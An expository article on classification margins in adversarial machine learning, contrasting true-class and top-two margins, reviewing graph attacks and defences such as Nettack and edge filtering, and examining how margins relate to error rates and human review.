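# Classification margin as a measure of robustness, and its use in sending uncertain predictions to human review

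## What a classification margin is

A classification margin is the gap between the score a classifier gives one class and the highest score it gives any other class. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes, such as scientific papers into topics. Its performance is usually measured by accuracy, the share of inputs it sorts correctly. The margin distinguishes a near miss from a prediction that gives the correct topic almost no chance, whereas accuracy counts both as wrong. Researchers who study deliberate attacks on classifiers use the margin to measure how badly an attack has damaged a prediction, and some have argued that it is also relevant to whether a person would notice the damage.

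In machine learning, "margin" can also mean the distance from an input to the point at which the predicted class changes. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, reserve "margin" for that distance and call a gap between scores a "logit margin". "Boundary distance" is a safer name for the distance, and it leaves "margin" free to mean the gap between scores.

### From scores to a label

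A classifier with $K$ classes assigns an input $K$ scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these raw scores are called logits and can be any real number.

Logits are hard to read on their own, since a score of 4 means little until one knows what the other classes got. Most classifiers therefore pass them through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities:

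$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to 1. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so softmax never changes the predicted label.

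The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a work on classifiers that may decline to answer, describes the simplest way to use it, which is to accept a prediction only if its confidence meets a set threshold. Many systems send the other predictions to a person.

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1, but they are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. When a model is calibrated, predictions made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

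### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term more broadly as a modified test input that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave. This definition doesn't require the change to be small. But replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog shows nothing about the classifier, so researchers set an attack budget, which is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make.

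For images the budget is often a limit per pixel. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, let the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Small budgets can do a lot of harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network got only 12.0% of the images right when the attacker had $\epsilon = 0.1$ to spend. (With their defence in front of it, the network got 94.4%.)

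A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations, and a common task is to predict the class of each node. The classifiers discussed here, graph convolutional networks, mix a node's own features with those of its neighbours, so a paper's predicted topic depends partly on the papers it is linked to. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for one node by editing the links around it, or even by editing other nodes. Because an edge is either present or absent and can't be changed slightly, the attacker's budget for edges is the number of changes rather than their size.

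Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, cap the total number of edges and features an attacker can flip at $\Delta$. In their tests on standard graph models, they set $\Delta$ to the target's number of neighbours plus two (five changes for a node with three neighbours), because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. They doubted that this cap alone would keep an attack inconspicuous, so they also required the altered graph to have a similar distribution of connections per node, and allowed only new features that plausibly occur alongside the existing ones. Without that last rule, their attack inserted words such as "david" into the word lists of papers on neural networks, which a human reader could easily spot.

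### Two quantities that share a name

An attack within a given budget either changes the label or does not. To say more than that, one has to go back to the scores. Write $s_c$ for the score of class $c$, whether a logit or a probability, and $y$ for the correct class. The true-class margin is

$$m_{\text{true}} = s_y - \max_{c \neq y} s_c$$

that is, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. At zero there is a tie, which Ding and colleagues count as an error. Computed on probabilities, it runs from −1 to 1.

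Zügner and colleagues named this quantity "the classification margin" when they reported their results, and calculated it using the known correct label of each target. Wu, Wang and colleagues adopted the name and the formula in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019). *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification* (2018) has the same formula under the name "margin of classification", and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to raw scores.

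The top-two margin is

$$m_{\text{top}} = s_{(1)} - s_{(2)}$$

where $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score and $s_{(2)}$ the second highest. It is never negative, and the correct class appears nowhere in it. That makes it useful wherever nobody knows the answer yet. *A Novel Active Learning Approach to Label One Million Unknown Malware Variants* (2025), for example, uses the gap between the two most probable classes as a measure of uncertainty when choosing which files to have labelled. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), a paper on eye scans, looks at predictions both ways. One set of plots there compares the probability of the true class with that of its strongest competitor, and another shows the gap between winner and runner-up.

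Papers use "margin" or "classification margin" for both quantities and for several others. In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the "classification margin" compares the probability of the correct class after an attack with its probability before, and does not involve any rival class. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) defines the margin as the smallest lead the predicted class can have over a given rival under any change the budget permits. If that lead is positive against every rival, no permitted attack can change the label, although the label may already be wrong. Zhang and Liang's formula looks just like the true-class margin, but they work with a defence that adds random noise to the image, and their "probability" of a class is the chance, over that noise, that the classifier picks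 it, rather than a softmax output.

The name is little help in telling which margin is meant, so it is better to check whether the formula contains the correct label. Computing $m_{\text{true}}$ requires that label, which is known in the laboratory but not in deployment, where the classifier is used to predict it and only $m_{\text{top}}$ can be computed.

### When the two margins agree and when they part

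If the prediction is right, the correct class has the highest score. Both formulas then subtract the second-highest score from the highest, so they give the same margin.

If the prediction is wrong, the strongest rival of the correct class is the winner, so $m_{\text{true}} = s_y - s_{(1)}$. Flip the sign and split the gap at the runner-up:

$$-m_{\text{true}} = m_{\text{top}} + \left(s_{(2)} - s_y\right)$$

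The term in brackets is how far the correct class is below the runner-up. It is zero if the correct class is the runner-up, and positive if the correct class ranks lower. The two margins can therefore move in unexpected ways. Suppose output A below comes from an attacked input, and output B comes from the same input after a defence has undone part of the damage.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
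| True class | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Winning class (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Third class | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| True-class margin | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Top-two margin | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both predictions are wrong, so accuracy is the same for A and B. The true-class margin rose from −0.45 to −0.20, so the defence helped on that measure. But the top-two margin also rose, from 0.05 to 0.20. Someone who sees only the output would consider A nearly tied between two classes and B a fairly clear decision. If every prediction with a top-two margin below 0.10 went to human review, A would be reviewed and B would not.

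In the equation above, the correct class trails the runner-up by 0.40 in A. In B it is the runner-up, so that term drops to zero. The top-two margin grows by 0.15, so the total shortfall shrinks by 0.25. The defence lowered the third class's probability by 0.35, of which 0.30 went to the correct class and 0.05 to the winner. The third class's high probability had made the output in A look uncertain by keeping the top-two margin small.

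With two classes this cannot happen. When a prediction is wrong, the correct class is always the runner-up, so the term in brackets is zero and $m_{\text{true}} = -m_{\text{top}}$. As long as the prediction stays wrong, any rise in the true-class margin is an equal fall in the top-two margin. We can therefore infer from a rise in the true-class margin that the error looks less confident, but with more than two classes this inference needs evidence.

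Part of the relationship still holds with more classes. Since the bracketed term is never negative, the top-two margin of a wrong prediction can't exceed the size of its true-class margin. For example, a wrong prediction with a true-class margin of −0.03 has a top-two margin of at most 0.03. As the true-class margin of a wrong prediction rises toward zero, this limit falls. In the example, the limit falls from 0.45 for A to 0.20 for B, but A's top-two margin is far below its limit, while B's is equal to its limit.

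### Confidence, and the scale of the scores

Confidence and the top-two margin both describe how certain an output looks, and people often use them interchangeably, but they can rank outputs differently. The output (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) has higher confidence than (0.55, 0.23, 0.22), but its top-two margin is smaller, at 0.21 against 0.32, because its runner-up is much closer. The choice of measure does not affect the predicted labels, but it does affect which of these two predictions a system would select if it reviews the least certain ones.

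How far they can diverge depends on the confidence itself. At confidence $p$ the other classes share what remains, $1-p$. The runner-up gets at most all of it and at least an equal share, so for $K$ classes and $p$ of at least one half:

$$2p - 1 \;\le\; m_{\text{top}} \;\le\; p - \frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

With two classes, the bounds on the margin are equal, so confidence and margin carry the same information. With three classes and a confidence of 0.50, the margin can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The range is narrow again when confidence is close to 1. Wu and colleagues describe a node that their classifier assigned to the wrong class with a confidence of 0.998 after an attack. The other classes shared the remaining 0.002, so the true-class margin was at most −0.996, but the top-two margin was at least 0.996 and the output gave no reason to suspect an error.

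A further distinction concerns the scores that go into the subtraction. A logit margin and a probability margin always have the same sign, because softmax preserves order, but their sizes mean different things. With two classes and a gap of $g$ between the logits, the probability margin is

$$p_1 - p_2 = \frac{e^{g} - 1}{e^{g} + 1}$$

In a two-class classifier, a logit gap of 1 gives a probability margin of 0.46, and a gap of 2 gives 0.76. Doubling every logit therefore raises a margin of 0.46 to 0.76, and lowers an error's margin from −0.46 to −0.76, without changing any predicted label or the accuracy. Doubling the logits again raises the 0.76 margin to 0.96. Further doubling can barely raise the probability margin, whose maximum is 1, but the logit margin keeps doubling.

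Two models' margins can therefore differ only because their logits are on different scales. With three or more classes, rescaling can even change the order of predictions ranked by probability margin. For example, an input with logits (1.2, 0, 0) has a probability margin of 0.44, and one with logits (1, 0, −10) has a margin of 0.46. Multiplying all the logits by three changes the margins to 0.92 and 0.91, which reverses the order. In the first input, two competing classes reduce the top class's probability, and this effect shrinks as the scale increases. A review rule based on probability margins might therefore select different cases after the logits are rescaled, even though the classifier's labels stay the same.

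Some papers use more than one kind of score. The attack of Zügner and colleagues searches for the changes that most increase the gap in log-probability between a wrong class and the original one. This equals the gap in logits, because the softmax denominator cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. They then report the outcome as a margin in probabilities. When the prediction is already close to certain, a large change in the logit gap may barely change the reported margin.

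The practical claim for the margin comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that true-class margins rose under their defence. They concluded that the remaining errors would fool fewer people, since someone generally checks low-confidence predictions by hand. What does the margin measure about a classifier under attack that accuracy does not? When a prediction is still wrong, does a better margin make a human reviewer more likely to catch it?

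## How margin is used to measure the damage an attack does

The true-class margin became a common measure of damage in research on graph data, especially citation networks. Zügner and colleagues established this practice in 2018 with Nettack, an attack that uses the margin to choose each change to the graph. They also used the margin to report how much harm the changes had done.

### How Nettack works

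A graph convolutional network classifies nodes in rounds, usually two. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing its features, such as which words a paper's abstract contains. In each round, the network replaces every node's list with a weighted sum of that list and the neighbours' lists, then transforms the result using weights learned in training. After two rounds, a node's scores depend on its neighbours and their neighbours, but on no nodes further away.

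A neighbour's influence on a node depends on how many links both nodes have. If $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the numbers of links at nodes $u$ and $v$, each increased by one for the node itself, then $v$ enters the sum for $u$ with a weight of $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. Suppose an attacker links a target to a false neighbour that has only one other link. If the target already had three links, the false neighbour's weight is $1/\sqrt{5 \times 3} = 0.26$, but if the target had 98, it is $1/\sqrt{100 \times 3} = 0.06$. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* derives two rules from this weight, on the simplifying assumption that all false links are equally noisy: targets with few links are easier to attack, and false neighbours with few links do more harm.

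It is hard for an attacker to predict the effect of a change, because the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with only their labels hidden. Changing the graph therefore also changes what the network learns, and retraining the network for every candidate link would take far too long. Nettack instead trains a simplified substitute once, on the unaltered graph. The substitute leaves out the non-linear step between the two rounds, so its logits are a plain matrix product:

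$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W$$

Here $\hat{A}$ holds the link weights, $X$ the features and $W$ the learned weights. For a target $v$ with correct class $y$, Nettack tries to raise

$$\max_{c \neq y} Z_{vc} - Z_{vy}$$

which is the true-class margin of the logits with its sign reversed. The attack computes this quantity for every link or feature change it is free to make, carries out the change with the highest value, and repeats the search on the altered graph until it has used up its budget. A single link alters only a few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, so Nettack can update the scores without recomputing them all. The search is greedy: it never takes a change back, so nothing guarantees that five successive best changes make up the best set of five.

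On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers, about three changes were enough on average to make the substitute model misclassify the target paper when Nettack could alter both links and features. Changes to links did more damage than changes to features.

Zügner and colleagues tested each attack on an ordinary network trained on the altered graph. For each of five random divisions of the data, they picked 40 targets that the substitute had classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and twenty at random. They plotted each target's margin as a dot, for the clean graph and for each attack. On Cora-ML, the network classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph, 61% after an attack that added random links to nodes of other classes, 3% after a simple gradient attack, and 1% after Nettack.

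The number of correct predictions left barely distinguishes two attacks that leave 3% and 1% of targets correctly classified. A plot of the margins can still show which attack is stronger, because margins can keep falling after the label has changed. Margins are also useful when an attack mostly fails. In an indirect version of Nettack, which can act only through five of the target's neighbours, 67% of the Cora-ML targets kept their correct label. Only the margins can show how close each of those targets came to being misclassified.

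### What the same accuracy can hide

In the invented example below, two attacks on the same five nodes leave the same accuracy. The entries are true-class margins in probabilities.

| | Clean graph | After attack A | After attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Node 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Node 3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Node 4 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.93 |
| Node 5 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.97 |
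| Accuracy | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean margin | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Attack A brought every node's margin close to zero. The two misclassified nodes are only slightly below zero, and the three correctly classified nodes lost most of their margin, which the error count does not show. Node 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.15, and a slightly larger attack budget might well cause it to be misclassified. Attack B had little effect on nodes 1 to 3 but pushed the margins of nodes 4 and 5 close to the minimum. A defender would probably want to respond differently to the two attacks, but accuracy is the same under both.

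The mean margin also fails to distinguish the two attacks, since it is 0.03 for both. That value is fairly representative of the nodes under attack A, but no node under attack B has a margin near it, because the mean falls between a group of sound predictions and a group of very bad ones. The standard deviation does show the difference (0.09 for A, 0.80 for B), as does the mean margin of the errors alone (−0.075 for A, −0.95 for B). A plot with one dot per node, like those for Nettack, avoids the problem by showing every margin.

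A mean of probability margins depends on the scale of the logits. Take a two-class classifier and three inputs whose true-class logit margins are 4, −1 and −1. The probability margins are 0.96, −0.46 and −0.46, with a mean of 0.01. Doubling all the logits lowers the mean to −0.17, and halving them raises it to 0.09. The predicted labels are the same in all three cases, one right and two wrong, but the mean changes sign. A defence that only softens or sharpens the network's outputs can therefore appear to change the damage an attack does.

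### The experiments of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues relied mostly on average margins. They used Cora-ML and a second citation network, Citeseer, and chose 40 target nodes in much the same way: ten with the highest prediction scores, ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. On the clean graphs, these nodes had average margins of 0.693 in Cora-ML and 0.636 in Citeseer, so most started with a wide margin.

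The study that introduced the IG-JSMA attack compared it with random changes, Nettack and two gradient methods from research on images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows the gradient of the training loss, and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) follows the gradient of a class's score. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, but an attacker can only switch a link fully on (1) or off (0). If a function is flat at 0 and then rises, its gradient at 0 is zero even though going from 0 to 1 would make a large difference. IG-JSMA therefore adds up the gradients at many points between 0 and 1. It pushed margins lower than the other attacks did, and the margins varied less from node to node. In a separate test on 100 random nodes from Cora-ML, plain JSMA left 4% with the right label and IG-JSMA left none.

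The defence came from looking at what attacks do. In one example, Nettack attacked a paper by removing its link to a fairly similar paper and adding links to two papers that had no words in common with it. Wu and colleagues measured this overlap by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When they let the network learn how much weight to give each link, it gave low weights to most links between dissimilar papers. The attacked network had misclassified the target paper with a confidence of 0.998, but with the learned weights it classified the paper correctly, with a confidence of 0.912.

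They then replaced this learning step with a much simpler one that deletes, before training, every link between two nodes whose Jaccard similarity is zero. This barely changed accuracy on clean data, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer (after they set aside training runs with unusually low accuracy). The 40 targets fared as follows under attack.

| Network and attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defence | Mean margin, no defence | Mean margin, defence |
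|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | −0.833 | 0.299 |
| Cora-ML, JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | −0.828 | 0.419 |
| Cora-ML, Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | −0.839 | 0.242 |
| Cora-ML, IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | −0.897 | 0.397 |
| Citeseer, FGSM | 0.025 | 0.825 | −0.777 | 0.451 |
| Citeseer, JSMA | 0.05 | 0.775 | −0.806 | 0.501 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 0.025 | 0.775 | −0.787 | 0.421 |
| Citeseer, IG-JSMA | 0.025 | 0.800 | −0.876 | 0.495 |

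Without the defence, no attack left more than two of the 40 nodes with the right label. On Cora-ML, JSMA and IG-JSMA both left none, so only the margins show a difference between them. With the defence, ranking the attacks by accuracy sometimes gives a different order from ranking them by margin. On Citeseer, the network got more nodes right under FGSM than under JSMA, but its mean margin was lower under FGSM.

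The clean margins can also be used to calculate how much of the damage the defence undid. Nettack lowered the average margin on Cora-ML from 0.693 to −0.839, and the defence raised it to 0.242, recovering 71% of the loss. For the other three attacks on Cora-ML, the defence recovered between 74% and 82%, and on Citeseer it recovered between 85% and 91%.

These averages cover all 40 nodes, so they do not show how the margin changed for the nodes still misclassified with the defence. Wu and colleagues inferred from the rise in the average that the remaining errors were much less confident, but most of the rise could come from nodes that became correctly classified. Under Nettack on Cora-ML, the defence increased the number of correctly classified nodes from one to 24, which would raise the average a great deal even if the margins of the 16 remaining errors had not improved.

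The paper gives no separate average for those 16 nodes, but its published figures set a lower bound on the average size of their negative margins. The average margin under Nettack with the defence is 0.242 ± 0.728, where the second number is presumably the standard deviation over the 40 nodes. If so, the squared margins average $0.728^2 + 0.242^2 \approx 0.59$. Every margin lies between -1 and 1, so its absolute value is at least as large as its square, and the absolute values must average at least 0.59. The signed margins average only 0.242. Only negative margins can produce this difference, and each contributes twice its absolute value. Averaged over all 40 nodes, the negative parts must therefore be at least $(0.59 - 0.242)/2 \approx 0.17$ in size, which means an average of at least about 0.43 over the 16 errors.

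The average margin of the 16 errors also has a lower limit. The 24 correct nodes can't average more than 1, so the errors can't average less than about −0.90. Without the defence, the 39 errors averaged between −0.86 and −0.89. The remaining errors could have been half as severe as before or just as severe, but they can't have been mostly near misses.

### Counting changes instead of averaging margins

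Another way to summarise margins is to count the changes an attacker needs before a given share of the targets has a negative margin. Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, used this to test a defence that changes only which nodes serve as training examples. They had noticed that nodes with many neighbours in the training set were more likely to be classified correctly. So they tried training on the best-connected nodes in each class, and a procedure called GreedyCover, which repeatedly adds the node connected to the largest number of nodes with few neighbours in the training set.

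Their margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the correct class's probability and that of its strongest rival, which equals the gap between the two logits. The margin is unbounded, so a few extreme nodes could distort an average, and they used quantiles instead. To find the budget for a 10% success rate, for example, they took the 10th percentile of the targets' margins after each number of changes and noted the number at which it first reached zero. These are the budgets on CiteSeer for attacks that alter links through the target's neighbours, averaged over five trials.

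| Share of targets misclassified | Random training nodes | Best-connected nodes | GreedyCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 41.0 | 27.9 |

Here the attacker needs between 2.2 and 3.3 times as many changes. Over a wider range of tests, Miller and colleagues often found an increase of two to four times, but there were exceptions. For example, the choice of training nodes gave little protection when the attacker altered only features. Training on a larger number of randomly chosen nodes did not reliably produce the same benefit. On CiteSeer, the 50% budget was 6.7 changes whether 20% or 30% of the nodes were in the training set.

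Some targets are misclassified after one or two changes whatever the training set, so the number of changes needed barely differs between training sets, but the margin shows a clearer difference. For targets that started with a small margin, an attacker needed about 20 changes to reduce it as much as 10 changes did when the training set was chosen at random. Miller and colleagues concluded that the classifier was much less confident in the wrong predictions it still made. However, their curves show the median true-class margin. A less negative margin does mean a less confident error on their network of political blogs, which has only two classes. The margin alone can't establish this on Cora, which has seven classes, or CiteSeer, which has six.

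The same curves show why the rate of decline is a poor summary on its own, since a margin that falls slowly from 1 may cross zero before one that falls quickly from 5. Among targets with large margins, those under random training lost margin faster but were less vulnerable because they started from a much higher level.

The political blogs were hard to attack, and 50 changes usually did not produce an error, so an accuracy count would have shown very little. Miller and colleagues instead measured how many changes it took to make the correct class less than one and a half times as probable as its rival, which in a two-class problem means a probability below 0.6. With random training, the median target stayed above that threshold for about 42 changes, and with GreedyCover it stayed above for all 50. With the best-connected nodes as the training set, it was below the threshold after less than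 one change on average. Training on those nodes had helped a great deal on CiteSeer but evidently made predictions on the blogs precarious, and detecting this required a margin threshold above zero.

Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, repeated the work with more attacks and eight kinds of classifier, and again counted the changes needed to turn a margin negative. GreedyCover more than doubled that number on CiteSeer at several success rates when the attack went through neighbours. It helped less against attacks on the target's own links, where one or two changes were often enough. On PubMed, a larger network of papers on diabetes, random training did best. They attributed this to the targets' margins before any attack, which tended to be higher under random training. They also tuned the classifiers using a mixture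 of ordinary performance and the average margin of ten targets after five changes.

### Measures for image classifiers

Researchers who evaluate attacks on image classifiers have a related set of measures, which look only at the adversarial examples that succeeded. One is the average confidence in the wrong class that the classifier predicts. Another is the average probability that is left for the true class. A third measure, noise tolerance estimation, is the average gap between the winning class and the runner-up:

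$$\text{NTE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( p^{(i)}_{(1)} - p^{(i)}_{(2)} \right)$$

where $n$ is the number of successful adversarial examples and $p^{(i)}_{(1)}$ and $p^{(i)}_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities for example $i$. This is the top-two margin, averaged over errors. The name refers to the attacker's side. If the wrong class is far ahead, the adversarial image can absorb some further noise, such as from compression, and still fool the classifier. A high value is therefore bad for the defender, whereas a high true-class margin is good.

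The three measures can disagree. Of the two wrong outputs compared in the previous section, output B has the higher probability for the true class, 0.35 against 0.05 for output A. But B also has higher confidence in the wrong class, 0.55 against 0.50, and a higher noise tolerance. Whether B is less damaged depends on whether damage means how far the output is from the correct answer or how strongly the classifier predicts the wrong one.

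All three averages share a weakness because a defence changes which examples they include. Suppose an attack succeeds on five images with top-two margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, giving a noise tolerance of 0.46. A defence then corrects the first three images and has no effect on the other two. The noise tolerance rises to 0.85, as if the defence had made things worse, even though it corrected three images and harmed none. A fair comparison of errors before and after a defence would have to follow the same images through both conditions, or at least report the number of errors alongside the average.

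### When the attacker knows about the defence

The results from 2018 and 2019 are now mostly of historical interest because the attacks did not account for the defence. Nettack kept adding links to papers that had nothing in common with the target, and the filter of Wu and colleagues deleted those links. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. Designing one against this filter doesn't seem difficult, since the attacker can restrict the search to false neighbours that share at least one word with the target.

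In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) built adaptive attacks on seven popular defences, including the edge-removal filter, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence. All seven lost a large part of the robustness that earlier work had reported. Most were at best marginally more robust than an undefended graph convolutional network, and some were less robust. The team had surveyed 49 published defences, sorted them by type, and chosen from each type before running any experiment, so the seven were not picked for being weak.

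An attack can only give an upper limit on robustness, whether robustness is measured by margin or by accuracy, because another attack might do more harm. The filter's average margin of 0.242 on Cora-ML was measured against one attacker who did not know about the filter, so it gives little idea of the margin that would remain against an attacker who did.

The adaptive attacks also use margins as their objective. For a single target, Mujkanovic and colleagues lowered the true-class logit margin rather than raising the training loss, because a higher training loss does not always mean a stronger attack. Lowering the mean logit margin would extend this to the whole test set, but it has the same problem as reporting the mean. Pushing a node that is already misclassified from −2 to −6 lowers the sum of the margins by 4 without producing a new error, while pushing another node from 0.5 to −0.5 produces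 an error but lowers the sum by only 1. An attacker who minimises the mean would therefore spend the budget on the first node.

They used a remedy from earlier work by Geisler and others, passing each margin through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that is steep around zero and flat far from it. Moving a margin from −2 to −6 then lowers the output by 0.04, while moving it from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the output by 0.92, so the attack concentrates on nodes that are close to flipping. In a report on damage, though, that flattening would lose much of the information about how severe the errors are.

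Choosing the training nodes has held up somewhat better so far. Miller and colleagues tested their 2023 method against an adaptive attack from code that Mujkanovic's team published. Accuracy was higher with GreedyCover than with randomly chosen training nodes on both CiteSeer and Cora, for an ordinary network and for two defended ones. The attack targeted accuracy over the whole graph, and they reported the results as accuracy, so the test does not show what happened to the margins.

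### More recent graph studies

*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines "classification margin" as the change in the true class's probability, so its values can't be compared with ordinary margins. If an attack lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the value is −0.4, but the usual margin would still be positive if two or more other classes shared the remaining 0.5. A node whose true class starts with a probability of 0.3 can't score below −0.3 on the 2025 measure, however confident the classifier becomes in a wrong answer.

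*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, May 2026) uses the usual definition of margin, but to choose targets rather than to report results. It covers seven attacks, eight defences and six data sets in over 453,000 experiments, and measures damage by the misclassification rate, the share of initially correct targets that end up with a wrong label. Many earlier studies copied Nettack's recipe of ten nodes with large margins, ten with small margins and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues argued that this leaves out most well-connected nodes, so they used 50 targets: ten each with the most links, the fewest links, the largest margin and the smallest margin, and ten at random. Nodes with few links or small margins were easy to attack. Among the best-connected nodes, the attacks changed the label of only 5% to 28%, even though the networks had no defence. An average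 over Nettack's 40 targets would therefore overstate how well attacks work on graphs where most nodes have many links.

This seems to conflict with the original Nettack results, in which only 5% of targets with more than 100 links kept their correct label, compared with 0.3% of those with five or fewer. The attack budget probably explains much of the difference. Zügner and colleagues let the budget grow with the number of links, so a node with 100 links faced 102 changes, while Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five changes for every node. Both findings can be true, since a well-connected node is much harder to get misclassified with five changes than with a hundred.

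They also included a deliberately naive attack, which chooses links by the nodes' features and numbers of links, without gradients or a substitute model. Against defended networks on citation data, it had the highest misclassification rate of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 settings where the network trained on the clean graph, and in 18 of 45 where it trained on the altered one. This casts some doubt on the more elaborate attacks, and possibly on the defences too, which may have been designed around the typical patterns of those attacks.

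The strongest defence on the citation networks was GNNGuard, which filters links by the similarity of the nodes they join. It kept the average misclassification rate between 5% and 6% when the attacker could change a single link. But GNNGuard is one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported robustness to the adaptive attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues tried a version of one attack that optimises its changes directly against the defended network, and found only marginal differences, but they did not test attacks designed to get around a defence's central mechanism.

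On another data set, Chameleon, where linked nodes often belong to different classes, GNNGuard reached a misclassification rate of zero against every attack after deleting all the links in the graph. The rate covers only nodes that the network classified correctly before the attack, so it does not count the correct predictions lost by not using the graph.

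## How margin relates to error rates

Wu and colleagues' argument about human review depends on the assumption that a prediction with a small margin is more likely to be wrong. This usually holds for inputs that nobody has attacked. If a classifier's probabilities are trustworthy, one can use the top-two margin to calculate a range that must contain the chance of error. Separate theorems use a model's true-class margins on the training data to put an upper limit on the share of new inputs it gets wrong. These theorems apply to the model as a whole, so they do not justify trusting a single prediction because its margin is large.

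### From a margin to a chance of error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches, on average, how often it is right. Some of its predictions at 80% confidence may still be much safer than others. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions about videos with sound, uses a stricter condition, under which the confidence equals the actual probability of being right for each input.

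Under the strict condition, a prediction with confidence $p$ is wrong with probability $1-p$. Someone who knows only the top-two margin $m$ does not know $p$ exactly, but can narrow it down. The runner-up has probability $p-m$. The top two classes can't share more than the whole probability, so $p + (p-m) \le 1$. None of the $K-1$ losing classes ranks above the runner-up, so together they have at most $(K-1)(p-m)$, which means that $1-p \le (K-1)(p-m)$. Solving both inequalities for $1-p$ gives

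$$\frac{1-m}{2} \;\le\; P(\text{error}) \;\le\; \frac{(K-1)(1-m)}{K}$$

With four classes and a margin of 0.2, the chance of error can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It is 40% when the runner-up has all the remaining probability, as in the output (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), and 60% when the three losing classes share the rest equally, as in (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

With two classes, both limits equal $(1-m)/2$, so the margin determines the chance of error exactly. As the number of classes grows, the upper limit approaches $1-m$, which is twice the lower limit. The margin of a strictly calibrated classifier therefore gives the chance of error to within a factor of two for any number of classes. A margin of 0.9 means a chance of error between 5% and 10%, and a margin of 0.02 means at least 49%.

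### Margin, confidence and entropy as error detectors

Margin and confidence rank the outputs (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22) in opposite orders. Under strict calibration, where the probabilities are right for each input, the first prediction is wrong 40% of the time and the second 45% of the time, so the riskier prediction has the larger margin. This happens because margin also depends on how the losing classes share the remaining probability, which doesn't affect the chance of error once the winner's probability is known. *Knowing When to Answer* gives the general result that, under strict calibration, no score ranks predictions from safest to riskiest better than confidence does.

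The margin can predict errors better than confidence when the probabilities are right only on average. Suppose a three-class classifier makes 1,000 predictions at 60% confidence. In half of them the runner-up has 0.39, and 50% of these predictions are right. In the other half the two losing classes have 0.20 each, and 70% are right. Overall, 60% of the predictions are right, so the classifier is calibrated in the usual sense. Both groups have the same confidence, so only the margin, which is 0.21 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, distinguishes them.

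Another common measure of uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. It depends on the probabilities of all the classes rather than on one or two. With only two classes, all three measures rank predictions the same way. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) gives the two-class entropy as approximately $\ln 2 - m^2/2$. The approximation is good for small margins, and the exact entropy also falls steadily as the margin grows.

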